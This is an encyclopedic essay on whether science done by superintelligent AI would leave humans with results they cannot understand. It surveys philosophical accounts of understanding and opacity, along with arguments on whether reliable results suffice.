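# Loss of human understanding when science is done by superintelligence

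## What it means to understand a scientific result

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including research. If such systems did most of science, people might have true theories, working medicines and proved theorems that no human could explain. Some philosophers and scientists think this would be a serious loss. Others think reliable results are enough, and still others expect that an AI that could discover something could also explain it.

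Suppose a superintelligent system proposes a molecule for a disease that nobody can treat, and in a randomised trial the patients who take it recover while those on the placebo do not. Doctors now have good evidence that the drug causes recovery, but they do not yet know its mechanism of action, the series of steps in the body that leads from dose to recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) points out that a trial can establish an effect without showing how it comes about. Pharmacologists can then look for the mechanism. The worry is that they will not find it, because the system's account of the drug involves so many interacting genes and proteins that no one can follow it. No one could then say which patients the drug will not help, or what a small change to the molecule would do, without asking the system again.

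The same can happen in mathematics. A formal proof is written out step by step in a logical language that a computer can check, and Lean is the most widely used program for writing and checking such proofs. If a machine supplies a formal proof and Lean accepts it, the theorem is true, whether or not any mathematician can say why. Both cases have partial precedents. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without showing how they fold. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken needed a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations when they proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to keep neighbouring countries distinct on any flat map. Beisbart (2021) notes in *Opacity thought through* that no human could do that part by hand in a reasonable time.

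### Knowledge, explanation and testimony

The doctors in the example know that the drug works. On the traditional analysis, knowledge is a true belief that the believer has good grounds for, and it can be easy to acquire. A person who sees rain knows that it is raining, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) observes, but she may know almost nothing about why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding a result takes more than knowing it, because a person must grasp why the result holds well enough to explain it and to say what would change if conditions differed.

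An explanation is an answer to a why-question, such as a derivation or a description of a mechanism. It can exist in a journal that nobody has read, but understanding is a state of a person who has taken the explanation in. Carl Hempel, a leading twentieth-century theorist of explanation, wanted to keep understanding out of the theory because people can find a bad explanation satisfying and a good one unsatisfying. Henk de Regt, a Dutch philosopher of science, later replied that this worry concerns only the feeling of understanding, which people can have without understanding and can lack when they do understand. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people are prone to illusions of understanding. They often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle when they are badly mistaken. A test of whether people understand an AI's finding therefore has to look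 at what they can do, rather than ask whether they feel they understand it.

Much of what anyone knows rests on testimony, or accepting a claim because a trusted source says so, without grasping the reasons for it. Stephen Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* retells an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A family comes home to find that their house has burned down, and the fire chief tells the young son that faulty wiring caused it. Pritchard says the boy knows why the house burned down but does not understand why, because he has no conception of how wiring could start a fire. Grimm is less strict, and says the boy understands a little provided he sees that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound, though the fire chief understands a good deal more.

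If a superintelligence did the research, everyone would be in roughly the boy's position. Whether they could get any further depends in part on whether one person can give another understanding by telling them something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews this older dispute. Myles Burnyeat thought that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer as knowledge does. A teacher may tell her students everything she understands about diabetes, and they may still not understand it. In Grimm's counterexample, someone arrives late and says "traffic", and the person waiting understands at once because they already have the relevant concepts. Defenders of testimony generalise from this, arguing that understanding passes about as easily as knowledge when the listener has the right conceptual background. On this view, the drug is a hard case only if people lack that background and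 cannot acquire it.

### Three accounts of understanding

De Regt developed his account with Dennis Dieks in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), which tied understanding a phenomenon to having an intelligible theory of it. By their test, a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. For example, a physicist who understands the theory of gases as moving molecules can see, without putting in any numbers, that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, adopt this test as a starting point for thinking about AI scientists.

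On this account, scientists lose understanding when they have to run the machine to learn even roughly what the answer will be. The loss need not be permanent, because a theory that baffles one generation of scientists may become intelligible to the next. Which theories count as intelligible depends on context, and de Regt and Dieks hold that it changes over time. Lord Kelvin thought that understanding something in physics meant being able to make a mechanical model of it. Quantum theory did not meet that standard, and physicists found other tools.

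James Woodward (1997) argued that a good explanation gives grounds for expecting the outcome and also shows how the outcome would have changed had the starting conditions been different. People can therefore use it to answer what he called "what if things had been different" questions. Grimm applies this to understanding. A person who understands sees how a change in one thing would, or would not, change another, and so can answer such questions. In his example, a cook chopping onions understands that they are making her eyes water. A chemist who knows about the sulphur compounds in onions can add that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect, and that an onion without them would not. Grimm concludes that understanding comes in degrees. If the cook had to know the chemistry to count as understanding, someone could equally require her to know the physics beneath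 it, and most everyday understanding would no longer count.

On the what-if account, people lose understanding gradually, as they can answer fewer what-if questions, or only shallower ones. But anyone with access to a superintelligence could get the answer to any such question by asking it. Krenn and Champion imagine a similar oracle, which correctly predicts every particle experiment, every chemical reaction and the function of every protein, and they think scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions. Grimm's account gives a reason to agree. It requires a person to see for herself how things are related, whereas someone who consults the oracle picks up answers one at a time, as the boy picked up the cause of the fire.

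Alison Hills's account is the most detailed. Take a result and its explanation. In the list that Beisbart reproduces, a person who understands why the result holds has six abilities:

- to follow an explanation of the result that someone else gives;
- to explain the result in her own words;
- to infer the result from the explanation;
- to infer a slightly different result from a slightly different explanation;
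- to supply the right explanation when given the result;
- to supply the right explanation when given a slightly different result.

Scientists can therefore understand a result in some ways but not others. Beisbart thinks that computer simulations leave them without the two abilities that deal with variants. One of his examples is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, which predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can know the model's assumptions, its starting conditions and that the program solves the equations well enough, and to that extent they know why it gives 0.44. But without running the model again, they would find it extremely difficult to say what the figure would have been under a different treatment of clouds.

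Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding* that drawing conclusions, constructing explanations and answering questions take the same kind of cognitive ability as ordinary knowledge. If she is right, people who know what a superintelligence has found but don't understand it may just need to know more, which sounds easier to fix than a lack of skill.

### A pendulum with and without its formula

Suppose someone times pendulums of four lengths on Earth and writes down the results.

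| Length | Time for one full swing |
|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 1.00 s |
| 0.50 m | 1.42 s |
| 1.00 m | 2.01 s |
| 2.00 m | 2.84 s |

With enough rows, this table would predict the period of any pendulum within its range about as well as the physics formula T = 2π√(L/g), and a clockmaker could use either. In the formula, T is the period (the time for one full swing), L is the length, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared on Earth.

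The difference appears when conditions change. In the formula, the period is proportional to the square root of the length, so quadrupling any length doubles the period. A sharp reader might guess this rule from the table's entries for 0.25 m and 1.00 m, but the table gives her no reason to trust it for a pendulum of fifty metres. She also can't learn from the table how a pendulum would swing on the Moon, because gravity was the same for every measurement. With the formula, she only has to change g to 1.62 m/s² to find that a one-metre pendulum, which has a period of about 2.0 seconds on Earth, would have a period of about 4.9 seconds on the Moon.

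A pupil can take even the formula for a pendulum's period on trust. She can memorise it and answer questions about length and gravity without knowing why the weight of the bob does not appear in it. To understand that, she needs the derivation. If the bob is pulled a small distance x along its arc, gravity draws it back with an acceleration of about gx/L. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier bob, but the bob is harder to accelerate in the same proportion, so the weight cancels. Anything whose acceleration back towards the centre is k times its displacement completes a full swing in a time of 2π/√k. Here k is g/L, so the period is 2π√(L/g). Someone who has followed this also knows that the formula stops working on wide swings, because gx/L then overstates the acceleration. The true period is longer, by about 18 per cent if the bob starts level with the pivot.

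She would satisfy all three accounts. She can see without calculating that a pendulum must swing more slowly on the Moon (de Regt), and she can say what would happen with a heavier bob or a longer string (Woodward and Grimm). She can also reason from an effect back to its cause (the last ability on Hills's list), for example by working out that a clock with a metal pendulum loses time in summer because warmth has lengthened the rod.

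Many current machine-learning models, which learn patterns from large amounts of data, resemble an enormous version of the table. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, calls them phenomenological models, meaning that they have good empirical support for which things depend on which but leave the causal mechanism uncertain. A superintelligence might also have the equivalent of the formula and the derivation, but these could be too large for any human to hold in mind.

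### Opacity of the model and opacity of the thing modelled

A process is opaque when people cannot follow its relevant steps, even if they can check its results. Philosophers of science took the notion from Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), he called a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A proof that a student doesn't yet understand is opaque only in the first sense, because the student can come to understand it by studying. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings, because the computer takes too many steps, too fast, for any person or group to reproduce.

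People lived with opaque processes long before computers. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, gives the example of "sympathy", which was long the name for influences in nature and in the mind whose beginning and end people could see, but not what happened in between. Humphreys made a narrower claim about what was new, that before the 1940s nobody could automate the route from a theory to its applications in a way that hid the details from the theorists. He also distinguished a hybrid scenario, in which humans deal with science that machines carry out at least in part, from a completely automated one. He discussed only the hybrid scenario because he expected it in the near term. Superintelligent science would be much closer to the completely automated one.

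Beisbart objects that Humphreys's definition of opacity is too narrow. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She may still not see how the steps fit together, or what would have happened had one of them gone differently, so the simulation remains partly opaque to her. Beisbart therefore defines a method as opaque to the extent that humans find it hard to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. The objection seems to apply to machine-checked proofs too. A reader may inspect every line of a long formal proof in Lean and, like Susan, not see how the steps fit together.

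A scientist can understand how a model works without understanding the phenomenon it represents, or the reverse. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, illustrates this with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin that had more than 70 per cent of its neighbours of the other kind, until no coin needed to move. The board ended up segregated. Anyone can understand the model, but for years it did not explain why real neighbourhoods are segregated, because nobody had evidence that people moved because of preferences about their neighbours. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty", and she argues that it, rather than the complexity of a neural network, is mainly what stops scientists from using the network to learn about the world. Jensen disagrees and thinks that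 machine-learning models are usually well grounded in data and that scientists instead lack the mechanism, but on either view seeing inside the model would not be enough to understand the phenomenon.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that an opaque machine-learning method can be trustworthy for making images of black holes, provided that other methods give an independent check. They are more troubled by simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. No simulation has matched all eleven observational constraints that astronomers set. Nobody can say with confidence which features of the simulations explain their successes and failures, and understanding how a neural network works would not solve that problem.

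With the drug, people might not understand what the system computed, what the molecule does in the body, or both. Interpretability research addresses the computation by studying the internal workings of trained AI models to find out what they have learned. Even if it succeeded completely, it might reveal a biology too intricate for anyone to understand. If it failed, a pharmacologist might still discover within a month that the drug works in some simple way.

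### Three kinds of loss and one argument

"Losing understanding" can refer to any of three situations. In the worst, no human understands a result, and only a machine might understand it.

Sometimes only a handful of specialists understand a result, and everyone else takes their word for it. Most people already rely on specialists this way for most of science, and Humphreys notes that scientists divide up large pieces of work so that no one person understands the whole. Superintelligence could make the handful much smaller, leaving fewer people able to notice if one of them was mistaken.

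People can also understand a result they did not find. Krenn and Champion describe something close to this from Krenn's own research, in which programs design quantum physics experiments that no human physicist had found. In 2017, one program discovered a new way of entangling photons, and the physicists worked out afterwards why it succeeded, a process that usually takes them weeks. They later built a program, Theseus, that represents its designs as simplified graphs. From one of these graphs, they immediately understood the underlying idea and extended it to a more general case.

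An objection to one of these situations may have no force against another, and a result can move between them as people study it. The argument that the prospect should count against superintelligence is aimed chiefly at results that nobody understands. It needs four premises:

1. Science done by superintelligence would yield important results that people cannot follow.
2. Explanations, including the AI's own, would not close the gap.
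3. Human understanding has a value that the benefits of those results do not replace.
4. The loss is grave enough to bear on whether, or when, to build such systems.

Those who expect AI to explain its discoveries deny the second premise, and those who think reliable results are enough deny the third. Someone could also accept the first three premises but reject the rest of the argument. For example, a patient with the disease in the example above may agree that something valuable is being lost and still want the drug this year.

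The difficulty of establishing the premises depends on which account of understanding one adopts. If Grimm is right that understanding comes in degrees, the first premise is probably true to some extent already, and the dispute is over how much more true it will become. If de Regt is right, it may be true of one generation of scientists but not the next. Hills's list is the most useful in practice because it lets researchers test the second premise. They can give people the AI's explanation, take the AI away, change the problem slightly, and see whether people can still solve it.

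## The view that science without human understanding would be a serious loss

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined such a future in "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story in the journal *Nature*. The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose parents chose a gene therapy for them as embryos, now do the research. They share their findings by "digital neural transfer", which ordinary brains cannot receive. Human journals print translations of the findings, but these puzzle even the most brilliant humans.

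Some human scientists give up, and the rest become interpreters. They decipher old metahuman papers, take devices apart to find the physics behind them, and monitor a metahuman particle collider under the Gobi Desert with a neutrino detector whose workings they do not understand. The editor grants that metahuman science has brought many benefits and that humans are in no danger of extinction. But they have lost the hope of ever making an original contribution. The editor still defends the interpreters, partly because they may notice uses for a discovery that metahumans would overlook. Their work also adds to human understanding, though years behind the research. For example, experiments have confirmed one reading of some decade-old papers on genetics.

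For Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006), more than a hundred thinkers each named an idea that might be dangerous because it might be true. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, named "the end of insight". He wrote that computers were helping mathematicians find out what was true while leaving them less and less able to see why. If the rest of science went the same way, he argued, people would have to take its explanations on authority, as they once took religious dogma.

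Twelve years later Strogatz (2018), in *One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine*, described how this might come about. DeepMind's AlphaZero had taught itself chess and beaten Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, with 28 wins and 72 draws in a hundred games, although it examined only a thousandth as many positions per second. It seemed to have discovered principles that it could not explain. Strogatz imagined a successor, AlphaInfinity, that could make such discoveries in mathematics and medicine. At first its elegant proofs would show people why theorems were true. But machines would keep getting faster while human neurons would not, and eventually nobody could keep up. People would become "spectators" who could confirm the machine's predictions by experiment but had no idea why they were correct.

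The weak step in Strogatz's argument is the inference that people won't understand a machine's explanations because it works much faster than they do. A person can still read a proof that a machine found in a second, even if reading it takes a month. The argument requires explanations to become too long or too strange for people, which may happen but does not follow from faster hardware. Strogatz also makes a large concession at the end, where he says the lack of insight might eventually stop bothering people, since AlphaInfinity could cure every disease and humans managed without much insight for most of their first 300,000 years.

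### Control without understanding

*Between understanding and control* (2023) traces science to two kinds of question, "why did that happen?" and "how can that be used?" For much of the history of science, a good answer to one has helped answer the other. James Evans and Eamon Duede argue in *After science* (2025) that AI is separating the two questions. In their view, human control over nature is starting to outpace human understanding of it, and in some cases control seems possible without any understanding. Their article opens with Chiang's story, published 25 years earlier.

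In *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, compares the automation of research by AI to the coming of factories. Until now, he writes, a researcher has worked like a craftsman, choosing the question, designing the approach, running the experiment and interpreting the result. AI turns this work into a pipeline of separate automated steps supervised by a human. Researchers may lose sight of how a result came about, or what it means, just as factory workers lost sight of how the whole product was made. His main example is the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that aims to double scientific productivity within ten years by putting AI agents at the centre of research.

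The computational biologist Matthew Carter argues in *The Legibility Problem* (2026) that AI scientists have no particular reason to use human concepts. If they work mostly with one another, they may develop concepts that people cannot translate. The physicist Iulia Georgescu argues in *Science Needs Scientists* that telescopes and simulations extended what scientists could see and calculate, but an AI system can combine hundreds of sources of different kinds at once. Scientists may then struggle to retrace how it reached its conclusion.

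None of these three wants to stop AI-driven science. Jeannot calls its promise real and significant and asks on what conditions to pursue it, Carter says the answer is not to slow down, and Georgescu still expects AI to be fantastically useful. People who say nobody should build superintelligence mostly make a different argument.

The texts conflate four complaints: that science would fail in one of its aims, that people could no longer contest or correct its results, that humans would run out of questions, and that a shared culture of explanation would end. An obvious reply to all four is that most people already take nearly all of science on trust. Few patients can say how their medicine works, and few physicists can derive every result their instruments depend on, so it is not clear what they would lose if a superintelligence did the science.

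The best answer comes from *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), by the computer scientist Hoda Heidari and the philosopher Aydin Mohseni, both at Carnegie Mellon University. They assume that AI is more accurate and less biased than human researchers, so that their case does not rest on flaws that engineers may fix. They argue that trusting an expert is acceptable because someone in the community understands the subject, and other people can question that person and hold them to account. When researchers stopped doing calculations by hand, the understanding mostly moved to specialists, toolmakers and teachers. But an AI system can take over a task without any human having the understanding that went with it, which would leave no human expert to question.

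### An aim of science would go unmet

In their contribution to *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2023), Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman ask whose understanding matters if AI systems come to understand parts of nature that people do not. They allow that an engineer might be content to leave the understanding to the machine. But basic science exists to understand the natural world, and they conclude, "We cannot cede understanding to artificial systems." Jeannot makes the same distinction between science as a powerful tool for solving problems and science as a humanly understandable explanation of why the world is as it is. A complete set of correct predictions would give people the tool without the explanation.

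This complaint is about intrinsic value, so it would stand even if the machine never made a mistake and every medicine worked. Astrophysics is a good test of whether one believes it, because the field has no clinical value, as David Hogg points out in *Why do we do astrophysics?* (2026). If a machine worked out how the first galaxies formed and no human could follow the answer, it is hard to say what anyone would have gained. In the earlier drug example, the people who recover gain a great deal, and the unmet aim must be weighed against that benefit.

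Georgescu also argues that scientists must take part in research to understand its results. She takes from de Regt the idea that a theory is intelligible only to people with the skills to use it, and infers that understanding depends on human investigators. That inference seems too strong, because students learn to use Newton's mechanics without having discovered it, and Krenn's group came to understand designs that a program had found. Her argument supports letting people practise with a theory, but not having them lead the work that produces it. Two readers of her essay also questioned why the skilled users have to be human. Heidari and Mohseni reply that science serves human ends, and understanding serves those ends only if humans have it.

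The reply about trust somewhat weakens this view. If what matters is understanding something for oneself, most people already lack this for most of science, and a future without it would change their lives very little. To call the loss serious for everybody, defenders of the view have to say that it matters to people that *someone* understands, much as it might matter to people who never climb that someone has stood on the summit of Everest. Heidari and Mohseni say something like this, since the aim they defend is collective. People would also lose access to understanding they don't yet have. A patient who has never asked how her medicine works could take a course today and find out. If nobody knew, she would lose that chance, whether or not she would ever have used it.

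### People could not contest or correct what they do not understand

Jeannot writes that when scientists can follow a theory, they can find errors in it, form new hypotheses by analogy, explain it to other people and connect it to findings in other fields, as well as make predictions. He worries most about errors. Science normally catches its mistakes because the people who check a result have different equipment, training and incentives from those who produced it. In an automated pipeline, the same underlying model may propose the hypothesis, design the experiment, analyse the data and confirm the answer, with the same blind spots at each step. If developers then train the next model on the published results, it learns any mistakes in them as fact.

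Here understanding is valuable as a way to catch errors, so any other method that caught them would serve as well, and several do. Anaesthetists used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of its mechanism, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium without one. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin although nobody fully understands how it works, because clinical trials gave doctors enough evidence to prescribe it. Metformin is one of Carter's own examples, and it counts against his claim that discoveries people cannot interpret cannot be deployed. Trials run by people are also independent of the system that proposed the drug.

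But if the drug stopped working in some patients, a trial would not show doctors what to change. Those who did not understand the drug would have to rely on the system that might have been at fault to fix the problem. Heidari and Mohseni point out that a record of accuracy does not guarantee that a system will stay accurate in new areas or pursue the ends people want. They accept that this would be less of a worry if people could verify that an AI system shared their aims.

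They think human understanding would still matter even then, for what they call collective self-determination. People who cannot follow the reasons for a policy on vaccines or the climate cannot argue about it, and a society that cannot argue about what it does is not governing itself, even if it does the right thing. This is close to what Strogatz feared in 2006. Understanding is still a means on this view, but it is a means to self-government, which people may value for its own sake and which a more reliable machine would not provide.

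The answer to the reply about trust is strongest on this complaint. Patients can benefit from a drug recall without understanding the drug, as long as a few pharmacologists understand it, are free to speak, and do not all depend on the same source. Jeannot doubts that there will continue to be such pharmacologists. If an AI system does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a university has a reason to admit fewer students. Its output rises for a while, but later there are fewer trained scientists who could tell when the system is wrong.

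### New human questions would dry up

People have often found new questions while trying to understand something else. Evans and Duede argue that curiosity drove people to seek understanding, which led them to new methods and often to more control. If whole areas of science deliver control without understanding, scientists may become less curious and less engaged, and few of the algorithms that replace them have curiosity built in. Jeannot adds that no roadmap included penicillin, prions or the link between a stomach bacterium and ulcers, which researchers found while following interests that no committee had endorsed.

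The history of computing contains evidence against this complaint, some of it in Georgescu's own essay. In at least two cases, a machine produced something that people did not understand, and they became more curious. In 1953, Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou used an early computer at Los Alamos to simulate a chain of masses joined by slightly irregular springs. They expected the energy to spread out evenly along the chain and stay that way, but it spread out and then came back. Nobody could explain this, and the attempts to do so helped found the study of chaos and of solitons, which are waves that keep their shape as they travel. More recently, machine learning turned up unexpected oscillating patterns in data about elliptic curves, and mathematicians responded with new conjectures.

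But Fermi's group were surprised because they understood enough physics to expect something else, whereas a person with no expectations would see only one more output. The complaint is therefore probably wrong about the first generation to live with such results, because they would have a lifetime of expectations that the results could violate. It is more plausible about their grandchildren. Carter, citing the philosopher Brandon Boesch, thinks that human curiosity can't be eradicated and that people would pursue their own science in parallel. The evidence of harm so far is indirect. Heidari and Mohseni cite research in which AI use is associated with a narrower range of topics across science, though they note that more capable systems might correct for this.

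This is again an instrumental complaint, because questions matter for what they lead to. A superintelligence might well ask better ones, and the remaining objection would then be that the questions were no longer human. In Chiang's story, for example, metahumans might never think to look for a treatment that could raise ordinary minds to their level. The reply about trust has little force here, because only a small number of researchers supply science with its questions, and they could not do it on trust alone.

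### A shared culture of explanation would end

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described science as a republic in which each researcher makes independent judgements and adjusts to everyone else's. The Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science* draws on him to argue that debate, replication and peer review, which people mistake for inefficiencies, are how a community decides what to count as true. Jeannot describes the community renewing itself as supervisors pass on to students a sense of which questions are worth asking and when to distrust a result, most of which nobody can write down. He fears that science will split into a fast, opaque kind in a few rich institutions and a slower human kind that can no longer criticise the first. If AI systems also write and review the papers, scientists will no longer need to persuade one another.

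Carter expects that human science would become "archaeological". The editor in Chiang's story lives in a world where this has happened and does not think human science is worthless there. Its interpreters still train, argue and publish, and they are sometimes right. Something similar has happened in chess, where engines have been too strong for humans to beat for years. The organisers of the World Computer Chess Championship ended the event in 2024 because making the programs stronger no longer had any research value. Grandmasters cannot always say why an engine chooses a move, but Carter reports that they are stronger than any earlier generation because they study what the engines do.

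Chess is a favourable example, though, because people play it for its own sake and nobody minds that a machine could do it better. Governments fund cancer research to get treatments, and might not keep funding a human version that was slower and came second. The complaint therefore mixes two kinds of value. Scientific culture is useful because it trains people to catch errors, and many scientists also value it for its own sake as a way of life. As for trust, most people take part in science only through school, television and books. But teachers and writers have to learn from someone, and in Chiang's story the journals for human readers have become popularisations of work that their editors do not understand either.

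### When no single person understands

The claim that somebody understands the science is not strictly true of much present-day research, because no one person understands the whole project. Thousands of physicists and engineers worked on the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, and none of them understood all of the magnets, detectors, software and statistics. If human understanding required one person to understand the whole, people would have lost their understanding of particle physics long before any superintelligence.

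Heidari and Mohseni therefore say that a community can understand a result that no member fully grasps, if its members each grasp a part and rely on one another for the rest. The philosopher Kenneth Boyd warns that the idea of group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything. Heidari and Mohseni accept this warning, so they require the understanding to be spread across human members who can together check and contest the result.

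This works at the collider because the experiment can be divided into parts that specialists can answer for, such as the magnets. A physicist can also explain in one lecture how the parts fit together: physicists collide protons, record what flies out, and look for more events at a particular energy than known particles would produce. Without that outline, the group would be no better off than Beisbart's Susan, with every step checked but no view of the whole. The arrangement can still work when one component is opaque. Neural networks already help reconstruct collisions there, and physicists can test them on particles whose behaviour they know.

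By the same reasoning, the loss is less likely than Strogatz supposed, because a thousand people may be able to divide among themselves an explanation too large for one mind. This reasoning fails when the explanation cannot be divided. If the new drug works through hundreds of interacting genes, a group of specialists could each know everything about one gene and still be unable to explain together why the patients recover.

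## The view that reliable results are enough

Protein folding may be a real case of an explanation that specialists cannot divide among themselves. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape determines what it does in the body. Winsberg, in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, contrasts this problem with Newton's physics, in which three laws of motion and one law of gravity yield the orbits of the planets, the path of a thrown ball and the tides. Newton's laws can be so short because fine details make little difference at large scales, which physicists call scale separation. An astronomer can therefore predict a planet's orbit without tracking its atoms. In a folding protein, hydrogen bonds, electrical forces and the surrounding water all act at roughly the same scale, so a scientist can't ignore any of them.

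Eric Winsberg, a philosopher known for his work on computer simulation, argues that progress no longer requires simple theories. Scientists used to treat simplicity as a sign of truth because they tacitly assumed that nature is simple. The magazine's introduction to his essay adds that simple theories may suit some parts of reality but not all. If so, scientists may never find an elegant theory of protein folding, and an AI system that predicts protein shapes has not deprived them of one.

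This is a good argument against expecting a short theory everywhere, but people can understand a lot without one. A biochemist knows that oily amino acids tend to end up inside a protein, away from the water, and can say roughly what will go wrong if a mutation puts an electrically charged one inside. That would pass de Regt's test, even though she could not calculate the protein's shape.

### Justified belief without transparency

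If no one can follow how a machine reached its answer, people need another reason to believe it. For computer simulations, *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) offers one called computational reliabilism. Scientists could hardly believe any simulation's result if they first had to check every step of what Humphreys called an essentially opaque process.

Their answer adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine gives the drinker reason to expect another good cup tomorrow, whereas a good cup that a bad machine made by luck does not. She doesn't need to know how the machine works. But Durán and Formanek ask more of scientists than Goldman asks of her, because scientists must also have reasons for thinking the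 process reliable. These can come from four sources:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its output matches measurements of the world;
- robustness analysis, in which scientists build several different models and see whether they all give the same result;
- the history of successes and failures of the techniques that went into the program;
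- expert knowledge of the subject and of the software.

Two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy illustrate the second source. One represented individual people, and the other whole populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, which gave researchers more reason to believe the date. In the second, the epidemic infected 5 to 10 per cent more of the population, a difference the researchers could explain by that model's assumption that people mix evenly.

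Durán and Formanek rank verification and validation above expert knowledge, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic. They make an exception for fields such as climate science, where data for validation are scarce. They do not say how much each source should count, or where the chain of checks on the checks ends.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning and sorts the evidence of reliability into three types. The first is technical performance, such as a low error rate. The second is how well the system's concepts and assumptions fit established science. The third is whether the system survives debate, testing and replication by the relevant communities.

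Durán argues that accuracy alone does not justify believing a result. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe its classifications. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used no theory of it. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted the planets' positions well, even though it wrongly placed the Earth at the center of the universe.

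Computational reliabilism therefore relies on more human understanding than its name suggests. Durán can reject the face classifier because people already know enough about crime to see that the shape of a mouth is no evidence of it. If a superintelligence worked far beyond what experts know, the experts could still compare its predictions with measurements. But they could not say whether its assumptions made sense, and they might not be able to tell whether five models that agreed were really different. They would have to depend mostly on its record of accuracy, which Durán says is not enough on its own.

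### When a model only suggests what to test

Eamon Duede, who warned in an article with Evans that control is outpacing understanding, has also defended opaque models. His *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) relies on an old distinction between how a scientist arrives at an idea and how she shows that it is right. A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, as long as experiments then support it. Duede argues that scientists can likewise take hypotheses from a neural network and then test them.

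One of his cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometric and algebraic properties but did not know precisely what it was. They trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature, from geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, so some link probably existed. They then found that three of the measurements accounted for most of the network's success and guessed a formula that used them. A computer search found knots that did not fit the formula. The mathematicians revised it and proved the new version, and their proof does not depend on the network.

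The other case concerns where aftershocks strike. The best existing theory scored 0.583 on the scale that Wu and Zhang used, and a network scored 0.85. Geophysicists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. Nobody had thought these quantities relevant before. Duede points out that a theory built on them can be tested in the ordinary way, even if nobody ever learns how the network worked.

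In both cases, people ended up understanding more than before. Duede has shown that an opaque tool can be harmless, but not that science could do without understanding. He also says that opacity does matter when scientists treat the output itself as the finding, as in protein-structure prediction. Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, notes that scientists mostly accept AlphaFold's predictions without testing them, and she bases a trilemma about scientific knowledge on that practice. For outputs treated as findings, Duede thinks that only a transparent network could at present supply the missing justification, whereas Durán and Formanek think that evidence from outside the system can.

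His defence depends on an independent test. Doctors can test a new drug in a trial, but people could not independently test some other findings. Suppose a superintelligence designs a store for nuclear waste and predicts that it will not leak for 100,000 years. Engineers can test samples of the materials, but they can't wait to see whether the store holds, so their confidence has to come from knowing how water, metal and rock affect one another. In other cases people could run the test without being able to follow it, for example if the system had also designed the experiment and the instruments, or if a computer had checked a proof too long for anyone to read.

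### Results that people used before they could explain them

Defenders of this view often appeal to history. Newton published his law of gravity in 1687 and declined to say what caused gravity. Leibniz complained that a force acting across empty space was an occult quality, but astronomers used the law anyway, and in 1846 they used it to find Neptune. In 1915 Einstein explained gravity as the curvature of space and time, and his theory accounted for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. The deeper understanding therefore improved the results. Newton's readers were also in a quite different position from people using an opaque machine. They didn't know what caused gravity, but they could derive an orbit from the law and say how it would change if the Sun were heavier.

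Quantum mechanics is a better example for the defenders. Physicists have used it since the 1920s, and engineers have built lasers and transistors with it. The field has flourished even though physicists still disagree, a century later, about whether the theory's central quantity, the wave function, describes something real or only what an observer should expect to see. But physicists understand a great deal without agreeing on this very deep question. They can use the theory to explain, for example, why silicon conducts better when it is warm and why sodium lamps are yellow.

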